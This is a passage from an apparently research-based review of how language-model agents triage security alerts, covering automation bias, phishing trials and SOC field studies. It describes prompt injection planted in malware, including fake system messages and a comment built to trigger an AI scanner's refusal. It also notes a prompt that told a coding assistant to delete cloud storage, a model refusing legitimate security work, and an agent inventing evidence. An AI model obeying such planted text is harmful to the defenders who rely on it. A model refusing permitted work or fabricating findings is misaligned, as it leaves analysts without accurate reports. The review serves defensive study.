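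This rule targets false claims of authority, the class that had the largest effect on labels. It would fail if the attacker already had access to the trusted records, or if the model cited a genuine record that didn't justify the closure. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test it, so its effect on the miss rate and review load is unknown.

The best published result comes from combining defenses. Karanjai and colleagues used input filters, stricter instructions and output checks together, which reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks (about one in 12) still succeeded.

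The remaining danger depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants an agent to run a harmful command needs to succeed only once, while one who wants to stay hidden needs every alert from the intrusion closed. If an intrusion raises three alerts and each has an independent 8.4% chance of being wrongly closed, the chance that all three are is about one in 1,700. The real chance is probably much higher, because text that works on a model once is likely to work on it again. Sending some alerts straight to analysts, as Canale's second design did, reduces this dependence on a single model.

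### Planted text in real malware

Attackers have used planted text outside the laboratory since at least 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware prototype that contained instructions for any AI that analyzed it. The instructions failed against some models, and the program may have been only an experiment.

By 2026, the technique had spread to working malware. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Cisco's Talos research group collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. A false assurance from one family appeared word for word in nine other scripts, which Talos linked to at least four separate attackers. The most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35% of test runs.

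Some attackers try to stop the analysis instead of changing the verdict. SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, examined Mac malware that it linked to North Korea. The malware contained 38 fake system messages meant to make a model abandon its work. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script was designed to trigger an AI scanner's safety refusal before the scanner reached the malicious code.

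A refusal causes a silent error only if the surrounding software treats "no threat reported" as harmless, in which case the attack succeeds. If the software instead sends every refusal, timeout and incomplete analysis to an analyst, the planted text draws attention to the malware. SOCs need to send these cases to an analyst even without an attacker, since GPT-5 sometimes refused legitimate security work in SIABench.

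Fetterman is right that, in principle, defenders can always detect planted text in malware because it has to be readable. But Shah's results with commercial filters show that software can miss readable text that resembles its surroundings.

These cases confirm that attackers expect defenders to use AI, but the reports describe attempts against malware analysis tools, not SOC alerts that a model wrongly closed. A successful attack on triage would be hard to find because it would be a silent error. Attackers have also targeted a coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Shah cites an attack in which someone planted a prompt in a code editor extension, instructing the AI to delete cloud storage, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

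## Controlled experiments with security analysts

Requiring a person to approve every closure prevents silent errors only if that person notices when the model is wrong. Researchers can test this by showing analysts wrong verdicts and counting how many they accept.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving away passwords, sending money or opening malware. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts decide whether each one is malicious. Most reported emails are harmless, so the work resembles alert triage.

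Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that does this work, the Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent. Bono works for Microsoft and doesn't name the language model inside the agent. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and non-malicious, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

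- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and had no AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first. Every email came with the agent's verdict and a short explanation.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but had no verdicts and didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch. To create a miss, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and replaced the explanation with one written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one.

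The agent appeared to miss one of the five malicious emails in each analyst's queue and to flag one of the 20 harmless ones. According to Bono, the resulting 80% detection rate is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

### Where the gains came from

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This number is partly a calculation, because the Aware group reviewed all 25 emails in the experiment. Bono then estimated how they would have done if the agent had closed every email it classified as harmless and they had reviewed only the rest, which is how the product worked at the time.

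Much of the gain comes from giving analysts fewer emails to review. If 11 of 93 emails are malicious and the agent makes no mistakes, removing the harmless ones makes the queue 8.5 times shorter. Bono attributes about 83% of the gain to the agent's prioritization of the queue, including these removals, and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. With an 80%-accurate agent and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

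The reported 77% improvement in F1 score also assumes a perfect agent that closes emails automatically. The analysts then see only malicious emails, so they can't raise a false alarm.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer, depending on what the agent had told the Aware group.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the agent | Wrong answers without it |
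|---|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |

When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst judged only one such email, so these percentages represent about 26 of 56 people and nine of 52. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

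The agent's "harmless" verdicts also helped analysts, who wrongly flagged 35% of harmless emails without them and 14% with them. Analysts' willingness to believe the agent probably explains both results.

Analysts were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong "malicious" verdict. Bono concludes that they weren't accepting these verdicts without checking, noting that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails. That may be right, but the comparison is too small to rule out a fairly large effect. The emails were also confusing in themselves, since nearly half of the control group thought they were malicious.

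Two features of the trial make the 46% figure harder to interpret. The first is that analysts' pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. They earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless email. An analyst who knew only that 95% of the agent's harmless verdicts were right would expect 0.95 points from agreeing with one and 0.2 from disagreeing. Disagreeing made sense only if the email itself raised the chance of an attack above 20%. That is far above the cost rule's threshold for an expensive miss, so the trial rewarded more trust in the agent than a SOC facing such costs would want.

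The order of the emails may also have contributed. The Aware group saw the flagged emails first, so the planted miss was among 20 emails, 19 of them harmless. The control group saw it in a mixed queue where one email in five was malicious. The Aware analysts may have missed it partly because they had stopped seeing attacks. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate on these emails could separate the two causes, but Bono doesn't report it.

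### Automation bias in other work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI that suggested labels for data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI.

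The problem could be worse in a SOC than in Bono's trial, where both answers took one click. In a SOC, disagreeing that an alert is harmless takes more effort than agreeing, because the analyst then has to investigate it.

The closest parallels come from radiology, where wrongly reading a scan as normal is also a silent error. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looked for lung cancer in chest X-rays. In four cases that the AI wrongly labeled normal, they missed 2.7% of cancers without AI and 21% to 33% when they saw the AI's result, depending on how the researchers presented it.

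Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

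In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year of experience found a larger share of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono attributes this to junior analysts handling more phishing reports day to day. If so, recent practice at the task may matter more than years in the job. The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* worried more about over-reliance on models than about models inventing facts. The study calls for experiments that compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model.

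### Why people miss rare attacks

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a machine's advice. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In some experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change, so they seem mainly to have required more evidence before reporting a target. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The analysis found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the reported average.

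Professionals also miss a larger share of targets in real work when those targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a test session. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work, where cancer is rare, than in the test, where half the cases had it.

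Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback on every answer strengthens the effect, probably because most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Analysts who investigate one harmless alert after another may likewise learn to expect that the next one will be harmless.

A triage model changes the share of attacks among the alerts that people review. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, about one in 18 escalated alerts came from an attack, but only one in 2,500 closed alerts (0.04%) did. Most of the experiments used rates of 2% to 5% and asked people to find objects in images, so they don't measure how often analysts miss attacks in logs.

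*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. The researchers tried planting extra targets instead. Students searched 250 displays for a rare letter, mixed with 50 more displays that all contained it. With the extra displays, the students missed fewer of the letters in the original 250.

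A SOC could plant simulated attacks among its alerts, as airport security already does by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. It would need many different kinds of attack. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two letters, the benefit of planting targets depended on how often each letter had appeared among them.

### The case for and against automatic closure

Bono argues that analysts shouldn't review the emails an agent classifies as harmless, because reviewing them takes time and the analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. Skipping these emails lets analysts concentrate on the flagged ones, where they seem to use their own judgment.

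The obvious reply is that analysts with the agent still caught 54% of its planted misses, while automatic closure catches none. The trial's own numbers show what this is worth. Suppose there are 100 malicious emails and the agent flags 80:

| Procedure | Attacks found |
|---|---:|
| Analysts review everything without the agent | 79 |
| Analysts review everything with the agent | 81 |
| Agent closes what it calls harmless, analysts review the rest | 70 |

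The analysts confirm 88% of the flagged attacks, or about 70. If they also review the 20 that were not flagged, they find 11 more. Automatic closure therefore raises the number of missed attacks from 19 to 30.

Bono reports the 0.70 and 0.79 as recall, the share of attacks found, and notes that the difference is not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that recall did not fall, because after adjustment for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss is four percentage points and the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of eight. One aim of the trial was to test whether recall stayed within about three points of manual work, but the trial was too small to determine this. It also used only 11 different malicious emails.

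Automatic closure can outperform the control group if the agent misses few enough attacks. Analysts confirm 88% of the attacks that the agent passes to them, so with a perfect agent they would find 88% of all attacks. To match the control group's 79%, the agent must find about 90%. The agent in *SIR-Bench* found 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%), comfortably above that threshold. Gemini 4 would fall well below it, since it lost nearly a third of the detected attacks in the first design that Canale tested. A SOC therefore needs to know its own agent's miss rate, which automatic closure hides.

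Reviewing emails that the agent calls harmless is also fairly cheap in this trial. Analysts with the agent spent about 1.8 minutes on each non-malicious email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but they are almost certainly minutes, because nobody could review 25 emails in 50 seconds.) About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's live sample were malicious. At that rate, 100 emails that an 80%-accurate agent calls harmless would include about 2.7 attacks. Reviewing all 100 would take three hours and cost $225 at the earlier rate of $25 for 20 minutes. Analysts who catch 54% of the attacks would find 1.5, at about $150 each.

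They would also wrongly flag about 14 harmless emails. If each of those costs another $25 to sort out, the cost of review rises to just under $400 per attack. Review is worthwhile if a missed phishing email costs more than that on average. It might cost less, because at least one person has already recognized and reported the email, and it does harm only if another recipient falls for it.

The 54% is probably too optimistic. Bono created the misses from emails that the agent had recognized, but an agent's real misses are likely to be harder for people to catch too. Attacks will also be much rarer among closed alerts than in this trial, where they were one in 20. Both points support Bono's position, since reviewers might not be worth paying if they caught only 10% of misses.

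Human analysts are also an inconsistent standard. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), analysts at one SOC worked through a queue of 2,000 unranked alerts. One escalated 62% of them, another 24% and a third 17%, and their agreement was barely above chance. Two analysts agreed much more on a queue selected by a machine-learning system (not a language model). However, the four analysts in the study made 13,798 decisions in sessions of about 45 minutes, or less than two seconds per decision, so the results reflect snap judgments.

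Although AIDA has a low miss rate, its developers, Tsegai and colleagues, present it as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

Automatic closure is defensible for phishing reports if an agent has a low, well-measured miss rate. The trial doesn't justify extending it to alerts where a miss could cost $100,000, because even a reviewer who catches few of those attacks can be worth the money. A SOC also has options between reviewing every closure and none, such as checking a random sample without showing reviewers the model's verdict.

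### People working with and without a model

Other experiments compare people's work with and without AI, usually without planting errors. In an earlier Microsoft trial, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, 147 experienced security professionals did security tasks, some of them using the company's Copilot for Security. Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* reports gains of 7% in accuracy and 22% in speed from the company's trials. Microsoft has also studied its tools in live operations.

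Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested Dropzone AI's product in simulated investigations. Analysts who used it were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives smaller differences in accuracy: 97% with the tool and 86% without it in one scenario, and 85% and 81% in the other. The two reports may measure accuracy differently. These averages don't show what analysts did when the tool was wrong.

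*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), by Tariq, Singh and colleagues at the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes a smaller experiment that gives more detail. In it, 34 people looked for phishing emails with Llama 2 7B, and 24 looked for intrusions in network data with GPT-4. Both models date from 2023. The intrusion group studied or researched cybersecurity, but none was a professional analyst.

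| Task | Missed by the model alone | Missed by people alone | Missed by people with the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 0% | 9% | 6% |
| Intrusion detection | 50% | 41% | 25% |

In the intrusion task, people working with GPT-4 missed fewer attacks than people alone or GPT-4 alone, which suggests that each detected some attacks that the other missed. But everyone did the unaided part first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Each person also judged only two samples in each part.

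Across both tasks, people corrected their own wrong answer after good advice 28 times and gave up a correct answer after bad advice eight times. They also ignored good advice 14 times. Advice helped more often than it hurt because the models gave few wrong answers, although they were often inconclusive. A model that was wrong more often could do more harm than good if people responded to its advice in the same way.

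### Explanations and confidence displays

A reviewer might catch more errors if the model's explanations were good. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2025), Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. A GPT-based system generated the explanations, but Rajhans doesn't name the version.

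| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence shown as a bar or color | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

An explanation of what would change the verdict might be that the alert would have a lower priority if the outside address weren't on a list of known threats. An analyst can check that claim directly. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

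The differences are large for such a small study, but the accuracy score combines missed attacks with false alarms. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that any of the four is better than a bare verdict. Rajhans describes the results as preliminary.

Earlier research may explain the differences. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes it as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A verdict that an alert is harmless is often hard to check, because the analyst has to look for evidence that the model didn't find.

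Confident wording is a particular risk. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, a definite answer from the model raised the odds that people would follow it almost fivefold. Showing a confidence score instead helps only if the score is accurate and the analyst knows how to act on it.

In another part of their simulation, Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who see a raw confidence score will escalate only alerts rated 70% or higher, instead of 50%. Misses rose from 23,693 to 32,490 with one classifier and barely changed with the other. These results show the effect of a stricter threshold and can't show how analysts respond to a display. The paper describes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but only as future work.

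Changing when people see the machine's answer may help more. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared two ways of showing a computer's marks on mammograms. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when both appeared together, and they raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to. In a SOC, showing the model's answer second would require analysts to form their own view of every alert first, which would lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

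## Studies of working security operations centers

Researchers in a working SOC can watch analysts use a model on real alerts, so field studies are good evidence of what analysts do with its output. But researchers rarely know which of the closed alerts were attacks, which makes these studies weak evidence of how often the final decision is wrong. In the experiments with analysts, researchers could count the wrong answers because they knew which emails or alerts were malicious.

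### The South Florida field study

Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida spent 14 months doing fieldwork in a large university's SOC, where they worked shifts as first-tier analysts. They built an agent for alert triage and used it on their own tickets. For the last four months, they also let other analysts use it.

The team presented an early version of the agent, the one that investigated the suspected backdoor, at a workshop at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. A newer paper, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), reports data on how people other than the developers used the agent. It covers 108 tickets that six analysts ran through the agent between April 29 and July 31, 2026.

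The agent ran on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a downloadable model with 30 billion parameters. It could search logs and look up addresses but couldn't change anything. For each ticket it drafted a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst could use the draft, edit it or ignore it, and remained responsible for the decision.

The SOC's managers gave access only to more experienced analysts, to reduce the chance that someone would overlook a mistake. All of them had worked there for at least six months. Three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets, so the results mostly describe those three.

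### What analysts kept and what they changed

The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst finally filed. In 98 tickets (91%), the final report included at least some of the agent's text. Analysts used the text essentially word for word in 35 tickets and wrote their own report in ten.

Analysts accepted the agent's judgment less often. They kept its verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and its recommended action in 74 (69%). In the 34 tickets where they rejected the recommended action, they deleted it and filed a report that called for no action, usually keeping most of the investigation. In two of those 34, someone had already taken the necessary action.

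The table compares the two sets of verdicts, using the paper's counts and totals.

| Agent's draft verdict | Filed as harmless | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes were toward harmless. They never overturned a harmless verdict.

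In the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to harmless, the analyst also deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty. Fifteen of these tickets came from a single detection rule for Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel lets someone reach a machine inside a network from the internet, and attackers sometimes use one to control a computer they have taken over. The analysts knew that students at the university commonly set up tunnels for their own projects, but the agent had no record of this, so it did not give a definite verdict.

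The analysts were probably right about most of these tunnels. But knowing that tunnels are usually harmless doesn't help them distinguish a student's tunnel from an attacker's. If one in 500 belonged to an attacker and a miss cost $100,000, a $25 review would still be justified under the cost rule. The analysts' experience also comes partly from tunnels that they or their colleagues closed for the same reason. If any of those belonged to an attacker, closing it would have made tunnels seem even more harmless.

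Deleting the uncertainty also removes it from the SOC's records, so a manager who reads the final report sees only that the alert was judged harmless. The agent's logs keep the original wording, but managers don't have access to them.

The agent made one clear mistake in the seven tickets that went from malicious to harmless. The alert cited a known data-stealing program as background, and the agent reported finding the program on the university's machine. Banstola and colleagues consider the other six judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the verdict depended partly on whether a failed attempt counts as an attack.

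### Why the study can't give a miss rate

Nobody independently reinvestigated the 71 tickets that analysts closed as harmless. The analysts had seen the agent's reasoning before they decided, so their agreement isn't a separate check of its accuracy. If one of the 38 harmless verdicts that the analysts and agent shared was wrong, it still counts as a match. In Microsoft's phishing trial, 46% of analysts accepted a planted false harmless verdict.

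Banstola and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. Even if the second group confirmed all 71 closures, the true share of wrong closures could still be as high as about 4%. The result also might not apply to the rest of the queue, because analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have avoided the unusual ones.

The researchers also argue that their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The analysts read the drafts, rejected some verdicts and demanded proof. One analyst asked where a domain name had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it. The researchers compared the drafts with the agent's search records and found no other invented evidence.

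This is reassuring about made-up evidence and needless escalations, but it is much weaker evidence about silent errors, because the analysts almost always used their judgment to make a verdict less serious. An analyst who routinely changes "uncertain" to "harmless" is judging independently, but that doesn't protect the SOC from a missed attack.

Missing evidence was more common than invented evidence. In 12 tickets, the agent's searches failed to identify the device, the user or the contents of the traffic, and the analyst filled the gap by hand. These gaps matter because Tsegai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 closed far more attack alerts when its searches returned nothing. The South Florida study doesn't report how often the agent and the analyst both missed something.

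### Screenshots made the drafts easier to check

In the first four weeks, analysts ran only 1.4% of the SOC's tickets through the agent. Its drafts described the results of each search in words, and the analysts didn't accept them even when they were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand, which used up the time the agent was supposed to save.

On May 28, the researchers added screenshots. Whenever the agent looked something up, an automated browser opened the corresponding page, such as a VirusTotal report, and saved an image of it. Use then rose, reaching 47.9% of tickets over the last four weeks of tracking. Of the 105 coded tickets after the change, 95 kept at least some of the screenshots in the final report.

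The investigation was the same as before, but the screenshot let analysts check it more quickly. A language model can write a convincing sentence about a search it never ran, and the only way to check that sentence is to run the search. The screenshot came from the browser, and GLM-4.7-Flash can produce only text, so the model couldn't have made it up. Analysts in this SOC also attached screenshots to the reports they wrote by hand, so the new drafts looked like finished work.

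The evidence that screenshots caused the rise is suggestive but limited. Only three coded tickets came before the change, and there was no comparison group without screenshots. The researchers also revised the agent's standard instructions in July, and the analysts had more practice by then. Still, the timing is consistent with screenshots being the cause, and the analysts had said they always attached them.

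A screenshot proves that a result is real, but not that the agent ran the right search. The results page may be empty because the agent searched the wrong log. This kind of mistake can cause a silent error, but an attentive analyst can sometimes notice it. In one ticket, with the help of the screenshot, an analyst told the agent that it had found no results because it had included only one type of log.

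Such corrections were rare. Analysts sent the agent a further message in only 17 of the 108 tickets. They pointed out a skipped step in four tickets and asked for a wider search in two. On the rest, they usually waited for the draft and then used it or didn't. Some may have looked carefully at the evidence without writing anything, but the study did not measure that.

### Analysts also changed the agent's instructions

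Analysts could rewrite the agent's instructions, including the order of its searches, the layout of its reports and when it should give up a line of inquiry. More of the draft survived when they did. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% for the 55 tickets with an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% for the 38 with the original ones. (A report written from scratch typically scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines.)

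Much of this improvement may come from drafts that look the way analysts want rather than from better investigations. The researchers' own revision changed only the layout, and the 15 tickets that used it had a median similarity of 94.2%.

Custom instructions can also pass an analyst's blind spots to the agent. In a message about a single ticket, one analyst told the agent that everything ending in the university's own domain was not malicious. As a standing instruction, this advice would affect every later investigation. It would prevent many false alarms, but it could lead the agent to dismiss an attack that came through a compromised university machine.

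### Time saved

The researchers timed each ticket from when an analyst loaded it into the agent until the analyst closed it. They had no records of how long tickets took without the agent, so they used the analysts' estimates.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate of time by hand |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of ticket |
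| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a saving of 30% to 50% for these three. That could be right, since the measured times include interruptions and so overstate the work involved. But people often misjudge how long routine tasks take. A5 reported saving ten minutes per ticket, and the measured times are not enough to confirm that or rule it out.

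The three analysts valued the agent. They asked when it would be back after maintenance, and by the end A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A2 also said the agent left more time for investigating tickets in depth. If so, the agent could reduce misses, but the study didn't measure how analysts spent the time they saved.

The researchers' presence probably helped too. They were colleagues who answered questions and fixed the problems people complained about, and a company that buys a finished product may not get that support. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project in which two researchers spent six months with a multinational company's security team. With 18 participants, they developed tools for writing log queries, finding machines on the network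 and tracing the causes of incidents. The staff were skeptical at first but kept using the tools after several rounds of changes.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

An older study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts volunteered for the project and worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organizations' networks. GPT-4 had no access to their systems, so they pasted whatever they wanted to ask about into a web page.

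Users asked most often about commands (31% of queries), typically to learn what a command they had found during an investigation would do. Another 22% of queries were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code and search patterns. Most exchanges were short. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, although one person sent about 600 of the total.

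Analysts asked GPT-4 for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves.

That conclusion fits the wording of the queries, but an explanation can also determine what an analyst decides. Suppose an analyst asks what a command does, and the model describes it as a routine software update but overlooks the part that downloads malware. The analyst may then close the alert without asking for a verdict. GPT-4's answers to questions about commands also often went beyond the question, pointing out suspicious behavior and recommending next steps. The 4% figure measures only how often analysts asked for a verdict, so it leaves out other ways the model may have influenced their decisions.

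The setup also discouraged analysts from asking GPT-4 for a verdict. GPT-4 couldn't search eSentire's logs or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential information, so it often had too little evidence to judge an alert. Analysts presumably knew that.

The researchers didn't score GPT-4's answers for accuracy, and they had no data on whether the analysts' decisions became faster or better. They did look at why some analysts stopped using GPT-4. Of 13 who used it for only a month or two, one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after it refused a request. Most of the 13 showed no sign of frustration. Other analysts kept using it for months despite apparent errors.

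### Microsoft's studies of live operations

Microsoft has access to data from many more SOCs, because organizations use its software to manage their security incidents. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that organizations' average time to resolve an incident was 30% shorter after they adopted Microsoft's AI assistant. The difference was statistically significant only in the third month.

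Organizations chose whether to adopt the assistant, so the study isn't a controlled experiment. A company that buys a new AI tool may hire more analysts or reorganize its SOC at the same time, and either change could shorten incidents. The researchers say that such unobserved differences prevent them from establishing the cause. They also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours, so the result may not apply to the longest investigations.

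The average time spent on an incident can fall because analysts work faster or because they dismiss incidents too early. If ten incidents would each take an hour to resolve properly, and analysts wrongly dismiss three of them after five minutes, the average falls from 60 minutes to 43.5, a reduction of 28%. There is no sign that this happened in Microsoft's data, but the study didn't measure whether the decisions were correct, so it can't distinguish faster work from hasty closures.

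The follow-up came closer to measuring errors. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, studied four outcomes:

- the number of alerts per incident
- the chance that someone reopens a closed incident
- the time needed to classify an alert about a possible data leak
- the time needed to resolve conflicts between device policies

All four improved with adoption, although the researchers again caution that other factors could explain the association.

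The reopening rate is the most useful of these measures for detecting silent errors, because people may reopen an incident when they find the original decision was wrong. A lower rate could mean that analysts made fewer mistakes, or that fewer people looked at closed incidents again, perhaps because the AI-written summaries seemed complete. A missed attack that nobody notices never leads to a reopening, so the rate can fall while the number of silent errors rises.

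Microsoft's marketing brochure *From Alert Fatigue to Proactive Defense* describes the 2025 study less carefully than the company's researchers do. It states that the assistant "reduces the number of alerts per incident by 23%", but the study supports only an association. Adopters might have had fewer alerts per incident because their analysts stopped attacks earlier, as the brochure suggests, or because they were seeing different kinds of incident.

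### What practitioners fear

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organizations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers (who test defenses by simulating attacks). The researchers asked each person to rate five risks of using language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview.

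Participants worried mainly that an attack could get through. Earlier research on security operations centers had found that false alarms were the main complaint. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees described the change: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

One SOC manager described how over-reliance might develop. People find that a model works in daily life and start using it for security. They skip one review because that is easier, then another, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone having approved the change. A few participants admitted that they already didn't always check a model's output. The real number may be higher, since people may not want to tell a researcher that they skip checks.

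Most participants wanted a person to review the model's work, and a majority thought models should err on the side of false alarms. They disagreed about how far to automate. One analyst thought automated responses were too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The head of security at the large company already used a model to automate part of the response to "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

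Participants had often planned safeguards but not put them in place. Almost all participants mentioned retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, but only one reported using it. Many also blamed errors on missing information about the organization. In one SOC, a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because nobody had given it information about them. Staff could see that error because it produced false alarms. If a model lacks the information that makes an ordinary-looking login suspicious, there is no false alarm to reveal the mistake.

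### How much autonomy people grant

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 892 posts from three Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters were much more negative than positive about letting models work without supervision. Many used a model to suggest explanations or summarize evidence but left the decision to an analyst. Some let it assess each alert first and had a person confirm the assessment.

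Only five posts described giving a model entire classes of routine work, from triage to response. In one, a head of security reported a system that rates the severity of incidents and can isolate computers or disable accounts by itself.

That number understates automatic closure, because a model can close alerts without being able to act on other systems. One poster's team used a model to assess noisy, low-impact alerts and sent only the outliers to people. Another poster praised an agent for turning half a million alerts and events a month into one to three relevant alerts a day. Even at three a day, the agent removes more than 99.98% of what it receives. The poster said the agent found things a person would have missed. That may be true, but nobody can judge such a system without checking some of what it removed.

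Nath and colleagues found more enthusiasm for filtering alerts with language models than they expected. In eighteen posts, people praised the models for classifying alerts accurately and removing false alarms.

The researchers couldn't verify who the posters were, and people who discuss AI on Reddit may be more interested in it than most analysts are. The latest posts are from September 2025, before many of the agents now on sale were released, so people may give AI more autonomy today.

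### Reports compared with logged behavior

The Reddit discussions and the eSentire logs show fairly similar everyday uses of chatbots. Triage and incident response were the most common uses in the Reddit discussions, at 43% of the posts that mentioned a use. They made up only 18% of posts about uses people had adopted, behind scripts and queries (28%) and reports and documentation (26%). The eSentire analysts likewise asked GPT-4 mostly about commands, writing and code.

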